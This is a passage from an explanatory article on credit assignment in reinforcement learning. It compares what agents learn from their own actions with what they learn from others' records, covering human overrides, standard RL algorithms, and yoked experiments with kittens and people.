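# Learning by Acting and Learning by Observing: Credit Assignment and Human Control of Learning Agents

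## What are credit assignment, active learning and observational learning?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions, or which parts of a system, were responsible for a result. Anything that learns from success and failure has to solve it in some form, because a result alone does not show what caused it. The term comes from artificial intelligence, mainly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through rewards. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski also finds versions of it outside the field, in disputes over whether a higher minimum wage reduced employment, in how courts settle fault and compensation, and in social norms, which depend on people deciding who deserves praise or blame.

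A learner can get evidence by acting and seeing what follows, or by studying what happened when somebody else acted. We need to define a few terms before asking whether observing is enough, and what changes when a human takes away some of the learner's actions.

### A robot with twenty choices

A robot that carries parcels across a university campus might make twenty choices on each delivery, such as which door to leave by, whether to wait for a lift and which side of a planter to pass. It gets no feedback until the end, when it receives a 1 if the parcel arrived on time and a 0 if it did not.

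The robot is the agent, a system that chooses actions, receives observations and feedback, and can change its behaviour in response. The state is the robot's situation at a given step, such as its position, its battery charge and the time left, and includes everything about the past that still affects the future. A real robot's sensors usually detect only part of the state. An action is one of the options available to the robot in that state. Its policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, it uses to pick an action in each state, for instance "at the main hall, take the north door seven times in ten".

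Reward is the feedback number at a single step. For this robot the reward is 0 after each of the first nineteen choices, and 1 or 0 after the twentieth. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

Here R_{t+1} is the reward that follows the action at step t, and the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, all twenty choices in a successful delivery have a return of 1. If γ is 0.95, the last choice still has a return of 1, but the first has a return of 0.95^19, or about 0.38. Discounting therefore reflects how long before the reward a choice came, not how much the choice contributed to the reward.

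In reinforcement learning, the action value, written Q(s, a), is the average return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy. Suppose that if the robot takes the north door, its delivery succeeds nine times in ten, whatever it does next, and fails the tenth time because the lift has broken down. The south door leads to a locked gate, so the delivery always fails. With no discounting, the action values at the start are 0.9 for the north door and 0 for the south. Once the robot is outside the north door, passing the planter on the left and passing it on the right both have a value of 0.9.

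All nineteen later actions have a high value, yet none of them made any difference. Credit depends on how much the values of the actions available at a given moment differ, and they differ only at the first choice. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler example, in which the first action alone decides the outcome, to build an intuition of what credit is. The survey notes that action values are the usual proxy for an action's influence, and that researchers agree on the informal idea of credit but not on its mathematical definition.

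The robot's situation also illustrates the difficulties that the survey lists. The effect of choosing a door is delayed, because nineteen other choices separate it from the result. Many of the choices have no influence on the result. Several routes may lead to the same place, so no single step on any of them looks necessary. Chance also affects the result, so the robot can make the right choice and still get a 0 because the lift breaks down.

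### Which moment, and which part

Working out which of the robot's twenty choices mattered is a problem of temporal credit assignment. Structural credit assignment means working out which components were responsible. Suppose the robot misses a turning. The camera software may have misread a sign, the map may have been out of date, or the wheel controller may have responded too slowly. If a neural network makes the choice, the same problem applies to each of its adjustable connections, which may number in the millions. Tavakoli (2021), in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, assigns structural credit to the internal decisions that could have been involved in producing an action, and temporal credit to the actions that could have contributed to a later outcome. When several agents work together, another problem is deciding which agent deserves the credit.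 Pignatelli and colleagues leave aside both this problem and the structural one.

A single reward does not answer either question. *Reinforcement Learning*, an undated introduction on a University of Wisconsin computer science site, contrasts this with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer for each example. In supervised learning, feedback comes after every action, which removes the temporal problem, and it gives the error of individual components instead of an overall evaluation. A robot would have far less to work out if an instructor marked each of its twenty choices as right or wrong, but the instructor would have to know the answers.

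The field traces the problem to Marvin Minsky's "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" (1961), which already describes both halves of it. Minsky started from games such as chess and checkers, where the win or loss is clear but depends on a vast number of internal decisions. If a million decisions went into a win, giving each a millionth of the credit would work, in his view, only where the parts receiving credit are nearly independent of one another, and machines built like that are correspondingly weak at solving problems. He also quoted Allen Newell, another pioneer of the field, who doubted whether "win, lose or draw" contains enough information for any learning in a reasonable time. In the robot's case, if each of its twenty choices has two options, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences, and one delivery yields a single yes or no.

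Minsky illustrated the difficulty of assigning credit to components with a system built by Friedberg, which generated random programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a program worked, the system raised the chance that each of its instructions would appear again in the same place. It learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed credit assignment, because instructions work in groups and rewarding them one at a time teaches the system very little. He suggested rewarding the achievement of subgoals along the way and training machines on problems ordered from easy to hard.

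The temporal half of credit assignment later became its own subject, as the title of Sutton's dissertation, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), indicates. When reinforcement learning researchers say "credit assignment" alone, they usually mean temporal credit assignment.

### Acting and observing

An active learner generates at least part of its training data through its own actions. A passive or observational learner trains only on data from natural events or the actions of others. In machine learning, "active learning" can also refer to methods that choose which examples a human should label, but that is not the sense used here.

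Tavakoli's account of reinforcement learning separates exploration, which is discovering useful experience, from credit assignment, which is putting that experience to use. An observational learner differs from an active one in leaving exploration to somebody else, who may do it well or badly. It still has to assign credit. Given an archive of a thousand deliveries by human couriers, for example, it must work out which choices mattered.

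How much a learner can learn from such an archive depends first on which of three kinds of record it contains.

- States only. A camera above the campus records where each courier went, but not the decisions or commands that took them there. From this a learner can pick up which situations tend to follow which. It has to infer the actions, and some of these may have no counterpart in its own repertoire, since a courier can climb stairs and a wheeled robot cannot.
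- States and actions. The record now includes what the courier did in each situation, so the robot can copy it. But nothing in the record separates good choices from bad ones. The robot has to trust the courier, and if the courier stops for coffee on every trip it will copy that too.
- States, actions and rewards. This record has the same columns as the log an active learner would keep of its own deliveries. The robot can compare what followed the north door with what followed the south door and, at least in principle, assign credit for itself.

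The last case is the most informative for comparing acting with observing. If a passive learner has every column of data that an active learner has and still does worse, the difference must come from how the data were produced.

### What acting supplies

Acting can give a learner at least four things that a record of others' actions may lack. These usually come together, so it is easy to credit the wrong one for an active learner's success.

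One difference is that an active learner can choose which data to collect. A robot that has never tried the south door can open it to find out what is behind it. An observational learner has only the data from what the couriers happened to try. If they all used the north door, even a million deliveries would contain no information about the south door.

A learner that acts can also choose its actions independently of hidden causes. Suppose the gate beyond the south door is only sometimes open, and a courier uses that door only on days when the porter has said the gate is open. The archive will show that the south door worked every time, but not that the porter had told the courier about the gate. A robot that chose its door by coin toss would soon learn how often the south door works overall. A hidden cause that influences both the action and its result, as the gate does here, is called a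 confounder.

Acting also gives the learner data from the states that its own policy reaches. Skilled couriers rarely get stuck behind the bins in a loading bay, so their records contain few examples of how to get out. A robot that steers slightly worse may get stuck there every day, and by acting it gathers experience of that situation.

Finally, a learner that acts can use the results to correct its errors. Suppose the robot overrates a short cut through the library. If it acts on that belief, it takes the short cut, arrives late, and lowers its estimate. A passive learner may make the same mistake and keep it, because nobody in the archive tested that belief. Correction needs a continuing loop in which an estimate changes a choice, the choice produces a result, and the result changes the estimate. A frozen copy of the robot's policy could collect data about the states that the policy reaches,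 but the results would not change its later choices.

None of the four has to come from the learner's own activity. A technician could toss the coin at the door for the robot, which would prevent hidden causes from influencing the choice without letting the robot choose its data. An instructor could drive it into the loading bay and out again. The question for the following sections is which of the four are necessary for learning from consequences and which a suitable record can replace.

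### On-policy, off-policy and offline learning

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for how a learner relates to its data. These terms depend on the behaviour policy, which is the policy that produced the data, and they do not correspond exactly to "active" and "passive".

In on-policy learning, the behaviour policy is the learner's current policy. The robot makes some deliveries, adjusts its policy based on the results, and then needs new deliveries because the old ones reflect a policy it no longer follows. In off-policy learning, the data come from a different policy from the one the agent is learning about. They might come from an earlier version of the robot, a version designed to explore more, or a human courier. Off-policy methods can use far more data, but their estimates are often noisier and slower to settle. They also rely on coverage, the extent to which the data include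 the states and actions that the policy to be learned would reach. Offline learning is off-policy learning from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, with no new interaction.

| Arrangement | Term | Is the robot active? |
|---|---|---|
| It learns from today's deliveries under today's policy | On-policy | Yes |
| It also reuses deliveries made by its own earlier versions | Off-policy | Yes |
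| It learns as it goes, while a human drives every delivery | Off-policy | No |
| It learns from last year's archive of couriers' deliveries | Off-policy and offline | No |
| It drives, and a human sometimes takes over | Off-policy in part | Partly |

### What changes when a human takes over

The last row of the table relates these distinctions to human control. In Minsky's simplest learning machine, the human trainer only rewards or discourages what the machine has already done. The trainer has to recognise success but does not need to know how to achieve it, and the machine chooses every action itself. In an override, by contrast, a human or automatic supervisor replaces the agent's chosen action with another.

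Suppose that at its eleventh choice the robot turns towards a road. A supervisor takes the controls, steers it back and drives it the rest of the way, and the delivery earns a 1. The robot made the first ten choices that took effect and the supervisor made the other ten, so the robot observed someone else's driving for half of the delivery. This affects all four things that acting can supply. The supervisor decided what data the second half would contain. The supervisor may have stepped in because of a cyclist that the robot's camera could not detect, in which case a hidden cause influenced both the action and the result. The states after the eleventh choice are the ones that the supervisor's driving reached. The robot also does not find out where its own turn would have led, so if the turn was a mistake, no result corrects it. If a log paired the robot's intended turn with the final 1, credit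 would go to an action that never happened.

How much this hinders the learner depends partly on how often the supervisor steps in. If it happens once in a hundred deliveries, the robot remains active almost all the time, although the few deliveries affected may well be the dangerous ones, where it has the least experience of its own. But a robot whose supervisor steps in at every junction has little to learn from except a record of the supervisor's choices.

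## How do learning algorithms assign credit, and whose actions do they need?

Suppose the delivery robot predicts that the lift will take 40 seconds, and it takes 70 seconds. The difference shows that the prediction was wrong and in which direction to change it. Suppose instead that the robot takes the north door and arrives late. The late arrival does not show whether the door caused the delay, or whether the south door would have been better.

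Abram Demski bases an argument on this difference in his 2019 essay *The Credit Assignment Problem*. A predictor receives the right answer after every attempt, so any change that brings its output closer to that answer is an improvement. An agent learning to act receives only the results of the actions it took. Those results do not show which actions deserve the credit, and even if they did, they would not show what feedback the alternatives would have brought.

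Learning requires a direction in which to change, which Demski calls a gradient. In his account, predictors get gradients "for free" and actors do not, so an actor has to get its gradients from a predictor. It first learns to predict its return, then shifts its policy towards whatever raises that prediction. Demski calls the argument intuitive and conjectural, and he names evolution as an exception, because each genome's reproductive success is already an evaluation. An individual animal cannot learn that way within its lifetime.

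If the claim is right, a learner can do part of the work of learning to act without acting itself. A robot can learn how long lifts take from the couriers' archive as well as from its own rides. Whether the robot must act for itself then depends on what its algorithm has to predict, and for which policy.

### Policy gradients

Readers of an earlier version of the essay offered policy gradient methods as a counterexample. These methods adjust the parameters θ of a policy π directly, without predicting anything. The simplest, REINFORCE, which Williams introduced in 1992, follows this formula:

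∇J(θ) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π(A_t | S_t) · G_t ]

J is the expected return, and ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that increases a quantity fastest, so ∇log π(A_t | S_t) is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The algorithm multiplies this term by the return that followed, so it raises that probability more when the return is higher. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as crediting an action with whatever happens after it, *post hoc ergo propter hoc*.

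The symbol E_π denotes an average over trajectories (complete sequences of states, actions and rewards) that the learner's own policy produces. The reason lies in how a trajectory gets its probability:

P(trajectory) = p(S_0) × Π_t π(A_t | S_t) × p(S_{t+1} | S_t, A_t)

Only the π factors depend on θ. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient then removes the terms that describe the world, so the method needs no model of lifts or gates. But each trajectory is still weighted by its probability under π. An agent that acts according to π gets this weighting automatically, because it produces the more probable trajectories more often. In an archive, how often each trajectory appears depends on the policy of whoever was acting.

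Suppose the north door is worth 0.9 and the south door, whose gate is now open half the time, is worth 0.5. The robot chooses each door with equal probability, and a single parameter, the log-odds of going north, controls the choice. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for north and −0.5 for south. The average update from the robot's own deliveries is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.1, which makes it more likely to go north. If the data come from couriers who go south nine times in ten, the same calculation gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.18, so the robot would learn to prefer the worse door because the couriers used it more.

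Practical versions subtract a baseline from the return, usually the state value V(S_t), which is the average return the policy gets from that state. This makes the updates less noisy without changing their average. With a baseline of 0.7, even the couriers' data would push the robot north in this example. But 0.7 is an average over the robot's own choices, and in a longer task the returns would still depend on what the couriers did after the door.

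Demski accepts that policy gradients partly answer his argument. He compares them to paying a chief executive a fraction of the quarter's earnings without knowing whether the executive earned it. Bad actions sometimes get credit, but over enough quarters the mistakes should cancel out. His reservations are that the updates are much noisier and that the mistakes cancel only if the agent gets into the same situation repeatedly. Researchers usually arrange this by dividing a task into separate episodes or running it in a simulator, which in his view amounts to a good model of the environment. For an agent acting in the real world, he thinks the necessary repetition could take longer than the universe will last, though he is unsure which assumptions the theorem needs.

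Exact repetition is probably too strict a requirement, since a neural network can generalize what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Policy gradients show that an agent can learn to act without learning to predict, so Demski's claim holds only as a point about efficiency. Most of the methods below add a predictor to policy gradients or replace them with one.

### Reweighting somebody else's trajectories

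Importance weighting corrects for data that another policy produced. If b is the behaviour policy, each trajectory of T steps gets the weight

ρ = Π_{t=0}^{T−1} π(A_t | S_t) / b(A_t | S_t)

The factors describing the world are the same under both policies, so they cancel. In the two-door example, the couriers' northward trips get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and their southward trips get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The average update is then +0.1 again, as it would be if the robot had made the deliveries itself.

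Over many steps, the weights become unmanageable. Suppose the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin toss at each of 20 steps, and the robot is evaluating a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. The coin toss matches that action half the time, so a whole trajectory matches with probability (1/2)^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. A matching trajectory has a weight of 1,048,576, and all others have a weight of 0. An archive of a thousand deliveries will almost certainly contain no match, so the estimated return will be 0. If it contains one successful match, the estimate will be about 1,049, even though the true return cannot exceed 1. The estimates are correct on average but vary too much to be useful in practice. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of deliveries keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, but it then depends on a single delivery.

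Many more trajectories match when the two policies are similar. If the behaviour policy took the robot's preferred action 95% of the time, about 36% would match. The correction would also be easier if the robot had already solved the credit assignment problem and knew that only the first choice mattered, since it could then weight by that choice alone and keep half the archive.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

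Two older algorithms learn action values one step at a time, which avoids weighting whole trajectories. Both use bootstrapping, updating one estimate from another instead of waiting for the final result.

| | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Q(S_t, A_t) ← Q(S_t, A_t) + α[R_{t+1} + γ max_a Q(S_{t+1}, a) − Q(S_t, A_t)] | Q(S_t, A_t) ← Q(S_t, A_t) + α[R_{t+1} + γ Q(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) − Q(S_t, A_t)] |
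| Next action used | The one with the highest current estimate, whether or not anybody takes it | The one that the behaviour policy actually takes |
| Policy evaluated | The policy that always picks the highest-valued action | The behaviour policy |

The step size α sets how far each update moves the estimate. Sarsa is named after the five items it uses: state, action, reward, next state, and next action.

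Suppose the robot's estimate for "turn left at the library" is 0.5, and the turn leads to a junction where its estimates are 0.8 for the footpath and 0.2 for the road. A courier turned left and then took the road, with no reward yet. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, Q-learning raises the estimate for turning left to 0.53 because it uses the highest estimate at the junction, which is the footpath's. Sarsa lowers it to 0.47 because it uses the estimate for the road, which the courier took. Q-learning estimates what turning left is worth if the best-looking choices follow, while Sarsa estimates what it is worth if the courier's usual choices follow. This difference matters when a human takes over a robot's controls.

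Q-learning therefore does not require the learner to have acted. If it keeps a table with a separate estimate for every action in every state, reduces α suitably over time, and the data keep including every action in every state, its estimates converge to the best achievable values regardless of who chose the actions. These guarantees weaken when a neural network replaces the table. Pignatelli and colleagues note that action values can diverge when an algorithm combines bootstrapping with off-policy data. If the data are a fixed record, there are no new results to correct the errors.

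Bootstrapping also relies heavily on the state to distinguish one situation from another. Credit for a successful delivery moves back from the twentieth choice to the nineteenth and so on. If two different situations along the way look identical to the robot, the algorithm averages their values and can't tell which situation led to which outcome.

### Critics and world models

Actor-critic methods are the two-part arrangement that Demski describes. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of V. After each action the critic computes

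δ_t = R_{t+1} + γV(S_{t+1}) − V(S_t)

If δ_t is positive, the outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and the actor makes the action more likely by changing its parameters in proportion to δ_t ∇log π(A_t | S_t). The robot no longer has to wait until the end of a delivery to learn. If it turns into a dead end, the critic's estimate falls at once, δ_t is negative, and the actor makes that turn less likely.

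Basic actor-critic methods still require the learner's own actions, because the actor follows a policy gradient and the critic evaluates the current policy. Off-policy versions relax this requirement by weighting the data or by having the critic learn Q(s, a) instead of V. A critic that learns Q(s, a) can evaluate actions that the actor would take but that whoever generated the data did not, provided its estimates for those actions are reasonably accurate.

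To plan with a world model, the learner first trains a model to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and action. This is ordinary prediction, and it can use anybody's data, because if the state includes everything relevant, the result of going through the north door does not depend on who chose to. The robot can then simulate deliveries under its own policy and learn from them by any method, including policy gradients. It can also combine experience from different people. If one courier walked from the north door to the library and another from the library to the laboratory, the robot can plan the whole route even though nobody ever took it.

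Demski gives the example of a company with falling profits. If it understands its production line and its market, it can trace the fall to a defective product or to a weak economy, and leave its strategy alone if the economy is the cause. This takes an accurate model. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out that an accurate forward model would let an agent compute values with no variance, but that learning one has long been a challenge, especially when there are very many possible states. Small errors also accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets an entire 20-step delivery right only about 82% of the time.

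### Credit in hindsight

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed working backwards from the result. Instead of asking what will follow from an action, their method asks how likely it is, given the state the agent eventually reached, that it took that action earlier. They write this probability as h and compare it with the policy's ordinary probability of taking the action:

h_k(a | s, S_k) / π(a | s)

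Here S_k is the state k steps later. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to reaching S_k, a higher ratio means that it helped, and a lower one means that it hindered. The action value is then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E_π[ Σ_{k≥1} γ^k · (h_k(a | s, S_k) / π(a | s)) · R_k ]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and R_k the reward at the later state.

In the original robot example, the north door succeeds nine times in ten and the south door never does. If the robot goes north seven times in ten, it arrives on time in 63% of deliveries. All of those on-time deliveries went through the north door, so its h is 1 and its ratio is 1/0.7. Multiplying 0.63 by 1/0.7 gives 0.9, the correct value for the north door. The south door's h and value are both 0. If the robot passes the planter on the left half the time, it also does so in half of its successful deliveries. The ratio is then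 1 for both sides of the planter, so neither gets more credit than the other.

The average does not fix the first action, so a single trajectory can update the values of actions the agent did not take. The agent learns h by learning to predict its recorded actions from pairs of earlier and later states, as *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. This is a prediction problem with known answers, which fits Demski's argument well.

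The actions still have to come from π, because h and the average are both defined for that policy. Reweighting could in principle correct for using couriers' data, but not for choices the couriers never made. If every courier used the north door, h and the couriers' probability of going north would both be 1, so their ratio would be 1 whether or not the door mattered.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on three small tasks, averaging 100 runs of each. In the first, every state in a chain offered a shortcut to the goal. The hindsight method that conditions on later states shifted towards the shortcut faster than an ordinary policy gradient, and its advantage was greatest when the policy rarely took the shortcut. In the second, the first choice decided the outcome but the states in between looked identical, so bootstrapping failed. Waiting for full returns solved that problem but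 was sensitive to noise in the intermediate rewards. The state-based hindsight method was the most robust to this noise. A variant that conditions on the return did no better than the baseline on this task, because it had to model the noise. It did better in the third task, a single choice between options with overlapping rewards, when the experimenters hid the resulting state.

Hindsight credit assignment needs to condition on something informative. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) uses a 100-step task in which an early choice leads either to a branch where the final action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Hindsight credit fails here because both branches end in the same observation. Estimating h is also difficult, and *GraphHCA* (2026) identifies this as the practical obstacle for agents built on language models, whose actions are pieces of text. The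 method in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) approximates h by running the language model again with the outcome included in its input.

### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard and colleagues start with the example of a football match. Alice is still learning the game and plays badly, but her teammate Megan, whom she has never met, turns out to be very good and scores the winning goal. An ordinary policy gradient would make all of Alice's actions more likely. A normal baseline does not help, because Alice had no reason before the match to expect more than an even chance of winning. Once she has seen Megan play, she can work out that the team would probably have won anyway and her own play deserves little credit.

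Their method, counterfactual credit assignment, puts this hindsight into the baseline:

∇J(θ) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t ∇log π(A_t | S_t) · (G_t − V(S_t, Φ_t)) ]

Φ_t is information from the whole trajectory, such as Megan's ability. It must be independent of the action A_t given the state. If it is, the update is still correct on average, and the variance of the term in brackets is no higher than with an ordinary baseline. If Φ_t contains information about the action beyond what the state provides, the baseline subtracts the action's own effect. In the extreme case, the agent attributes everything to chance and stops learning, which the researchers compare to learned helplessness.

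The agent has to learn Φ_t. One network extracts it from the trajectory and is trained to make it predictive of the return. A second network predicts the action from Φ_t, and training penalizes the first network to the extent that those predictions improve.

Mesnard and colleagues tested this in a grid world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room for no reward, collect ten apples in the second, and open a door in the third for a reward of 1 if it has the key. In the hard version, every apple in an episode is worth either 1 or 10, at random, so the apples bring in up to 10 or up to 100, and this variation obscures the door's reward. A standard actor-critic agent needed about three billion steps to reach an 80% chance of opening the door, while the counterfactual method learned quickly and consistently and beat both hindsight methods. In an easier version with constant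 apple rewards, the standard agent and the counterfactual method solved the task equally well, but the hindsight methods struggled, perhaps because their updates depend so heavily on an imperfect estimate of h. In a separate one-step task with almost no noise, the counterfactual method did worse than a plain policy gradient, because Φ_t was not perfectly independent of the action and the method attributed some of the agent's success to luck.

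This method also uses the learner's own trajectories. Its formula treats everything outside the current action as luck, including the agent's later choices.

### Hidden gifts

Alice could watch Megan play, but the agents in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026) cannot see the acts that benefit them. Malenfant and Richards named their test the Manitokan task, after a practice among Indigenous nations of the North American plains of leaving goods at effigies for others to use.

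Two agents share a grid world with one key and two doors. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each agent receives another 1 if both doors open. For both doors to open, the agent that uses the key first must then drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other agent dropped it there or has never touched it.

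Malenfant and Richards trained nine kinds of learner in ten runs each. All had some memory of the episode, and several were designed for cooperation. All nine ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. Some still opened their own doors and collected the individual reward. Others, including three methods that combine the agents' value estimates (VDN, QMIX and QTRAN), almost stopped dropping the key and lost much of the individual reward as well.

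The researchers then gave some of the agents extra inputs showing whether their door was open and whether they held the key, but this did not help. When each agent was told which action it had just taken, plain actor-critic agents, each learning separately, opened both doors far more often than random agents did. The more specialised learners still failed, including one using proximal policy optimisation, a popular method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Malenfant and Richards have not established why.

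These agents were all active learners, but acting was not enough. Without a record that it had dropped the key, an agent could not connect the drop with a reward that came much later and only if its partner did its part. Even the successful agents' results varied widely between runs, because the value of dropping the key depends on a partner that is also still learning. A correction term that accounts for the partner's learning made the results more consistent. It worked best when it used only the agent's own policy, although it assumes that the agent can separate the shared reward from its individual one. The task is a small grid with two agents, and Malenfant and Richards expect that richer observations, better memory or communication could make hidden gifts easier to learn from.

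### Whose actions each algorithm needs

The table covers the standard form of each algorithm. "No" in the last column means that the learner can use others' data, though some records may be unsuitable.

| Algorithm | Data it needs | Must the learner have acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Trajectories from its current policy, with returns | Yes, in the world or in a simulator |
| Policy gradient with importance weights | Another policy's trajectories, with the probability of each action | No, but the two policies must be similar if the task is long |
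| Q-learning | States, actions, rewards and next states, covering every relevant action | No |
| Sarsa | The same, plus the next action taken | Yes, to evaluate its own policy; from others' data it learns the value of theirs |
| Actor-critic | Steps taken under its current policy | Yes, except in off-policy versions |
| Planning with a world model | States, actions, rewards and next states, enough to predict what its plans would lead to | No |
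| Hindsight credit assignment | Trajectories from its current policy, and an estimate of which actions led to which outcomes | Yes |
| Counterfactual credit assignment | Trajectories from its current policy, and hindsight information independent of the action | Yes |

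## Do animals and people learn more from choices they make themselves?

In theory, several of these algorithms can learn from a record of someone else's actions. It takes experiments to find out whether animals and people learn as well from others' actions as from their own, and a fair comparison is hard to arrange. An animal that walks around sees more than one that sits still, and people who pick their own examples see different ones than people who don't. Any difference in learning could therefore come from the data rather than from acting.

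The usual remedy is a yoked design, in which one subject acts and a second receives the data that the first subject's actions produce. If the second learns less, the content of the data cannot explain the gap. The best-known yoked experiment used kittens, and machine-learning researchers later built a version with pairs of neural networks.

### The kitten carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein described the experiment in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963). They raised eight pairs of kittens in darkness until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at roughly eight to twelve weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked freely in a harness at one end of a pivoted bar, while the other sat in a small gondola at the opposite end. A mechanism copied the walker's movements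 to the gondola, so both kittens saw much the same thing. The carried kitten could move its head and legs, but moving its legs did not move the gondola. Two other pairs had already spent time in the light, in holders that stopped them from walking.

Held and Hein tested whether each kitten stretched out its paws when lowered towards a surface, and whether it blinked at an approaching object. They also used a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath one side and far below the other. Each kitten stepped down from a central platform twelve times. The walking kittens chose the shallow side every time, while the carried kittens chose the two sides about equally often. The carried kittens also failed the paw and blink tests, although their pupils reacted normally and their eyes could follow a moving object. They passed after two days of moving freely in a lit room, so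 the carousel had delayed their learning without damaging their sight.

Held proposed that an animal learns to guide its movements by matching each command it sends to its muscles with the change in view that follows. The carried kitten saw the changes, but its own commands did not cause them. Of the three kinds of record described earlier, it had the one with states only, because it had no information about what the walking kitten's muscles were doing. The experiment therefore shows that sights alone were a poor substitute for walking, but it did not test how a kitten would do with a full record of another's actions and their results, which nobody could have given it.

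The carried kitten may also have learned, falsely, that moving its legs doesn't affect what it sees, because whenever it moved them, the view stayed the same or changed for unrelated reasons. Hein, Held and Gower (1970) found that kittens that had been carried needed many more hours of walking to acquire the paw response than kittens that had always walked. They then let other kittens use one eye while walking and the opposite eye while riding. Each of these kittens passed the paw and cliff tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so a general fear of moving or a lack of muscular skill can't explain the failures.

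### Attention or self-movement?

Kittens carried in a gondola may fail to learn depth perception because they are bored, rather than because they are not walking. Walk, Shepherd and Miller tested this in *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens* (1988). Some kittens that could not walk watched toy cars race on a track. Others rode in a go-cart that moved when they closed a switch by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the shallow side of the visual cliff from the deep side, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to interest them did not. The researchers concluded that this learning depended on attention rather than walking.

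Their result refutes the claim that a kitten must walk to perceive depth, but it is weaker evidence that a kitten can learn without acting at all. The go-cart kittens decided when to move. The kittens that watched the cars often turned their heads, which also changes the view in ways that reveal depth. Interest and head movement probably supported each other, since a kitten that cannot look around soon loses interest. Attention could also explain the result from kittens that used one eye while walking and the other while riding, if they were less alert whenever they rode.

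*Where Is the Action in Perception?*, a study of a device that conveys information through touch, relays a different objection, which is that the carried kittens may have seen depth perfectly well but not yet learned which movements to make in response. All of Held and Hein's tests required a movement, so they cannot distinguish this from a failure to see depth. The possibility is still interesting for an account of learning to act, because it would mean that watching taught the kittens about the world but not how to use their own bodies in it.

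Experiments with adults support the same conclusion, though less consistently. Held and his colleagues had people wear prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. In 1958, people who moved their own hands while looking through the prisms learned to correct for the shift, and people whose hands an experimenter moved did not. In 1961, people adapted when they walked around but not when they rode in a wheelchair. In a 1964 experiment, riders steered the wheelchair themselves and still failed to adapt. They chose where to go, but steering with their arms did not use the motor commands that walking requires. People seemed to need practice at the particular skill, which controlling the route did not give them.

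Several other laboratories then found no difference between active and passive movement, and some produced adaptation with no movement at all. A mismatch between where people see their hand and where they feel it to be is a clue to the error, whoever moves the hand. By the late 1970s most researchers in the field had concluded that moving for oneself helps people adapt but is not necessary.

The results conflict partly because "passive" subjects can be in very different states of mind. When an experimenter guided blindfolded volunteers' arms towards a sound, one volunteer later reported having been practically asleep, while another reported having followed every movement closely. Yoking gives active and passive subjects the same sensory input, but they can still differ in what they attend to, expect or try to do.

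### Selecting examples or receiving them

Experimenters can give a human participant a complete record of what another participant chose and saw. Markant and Gureckis did this in *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?* (2014), where participants learned to sort circles into two categories. The circles varied in size and in the angle of a line across them. Some participants designed each circle they wanted to learn about and then saw its category. Yoked participants saw the same circles and categories in the same order, but didn't choose them. Others saw circles that the experimenters chose at random.

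People who selected their own circles learned better than the others, including their yoked partners, when the category depended on one feature, such as size. They had no such advantage when the category depended on a combination of size and angle.

Extra attention or motivation should have helped with both kinds of category, so it does not explain this pattern well. Markant and Gureckis instead suggest that data help more when they test the learner's current hypothesis. Suppose the true boundary is a diameter of 50 millimetres. Anna thinks it is between 45 and 55, so she asks about circles of 48 and 52 millimetres to narrow the range. Ben, her yoked partner, sees the same two circles, but he is still wondering whether the angle matters, and the circles do not test that. Somebody who kept every possible rule in mind would learn as much from Anna's circles as she did. But people usually consider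 one or a few rules at a time, so data that test one person's idea may be of little use to another.

The same account explains why selecting examples sometimes fails to help. People tend to start with rules about a single feature. If the true rule combines two, they choose examples that test the wrong kind of rule, and being free to choose does not correct the mistake. Selecting helps when people choose informative examples, and a teacher who knows the rule could choose better ones.

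### Free and imposed choices

Choosing what to learn about is different from choosing an action for its reward. To study choices made for reward, psychologists mix trials in which people choose freely with trials in which they must take a specified action. In both kinds of trial, people press a button and see the result, so the comparison avoids the main complication of the kitten carousel, where only one animal's movements had any effect.

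The analysis relies on the Q-learning update, cut down to a single step:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

Psychologists call the gap between the reward and the person's estimate (R − Q) the prediction error, and the step size α the learning rate. If Q is 0.5 and the reward is 1, a learning rate of 0.6 raises the estimate to 0.8, and a rate of 0.3 raises it to 0.65. Researchers can't observe α directly, so they find the value that best predicts the person's later choices.

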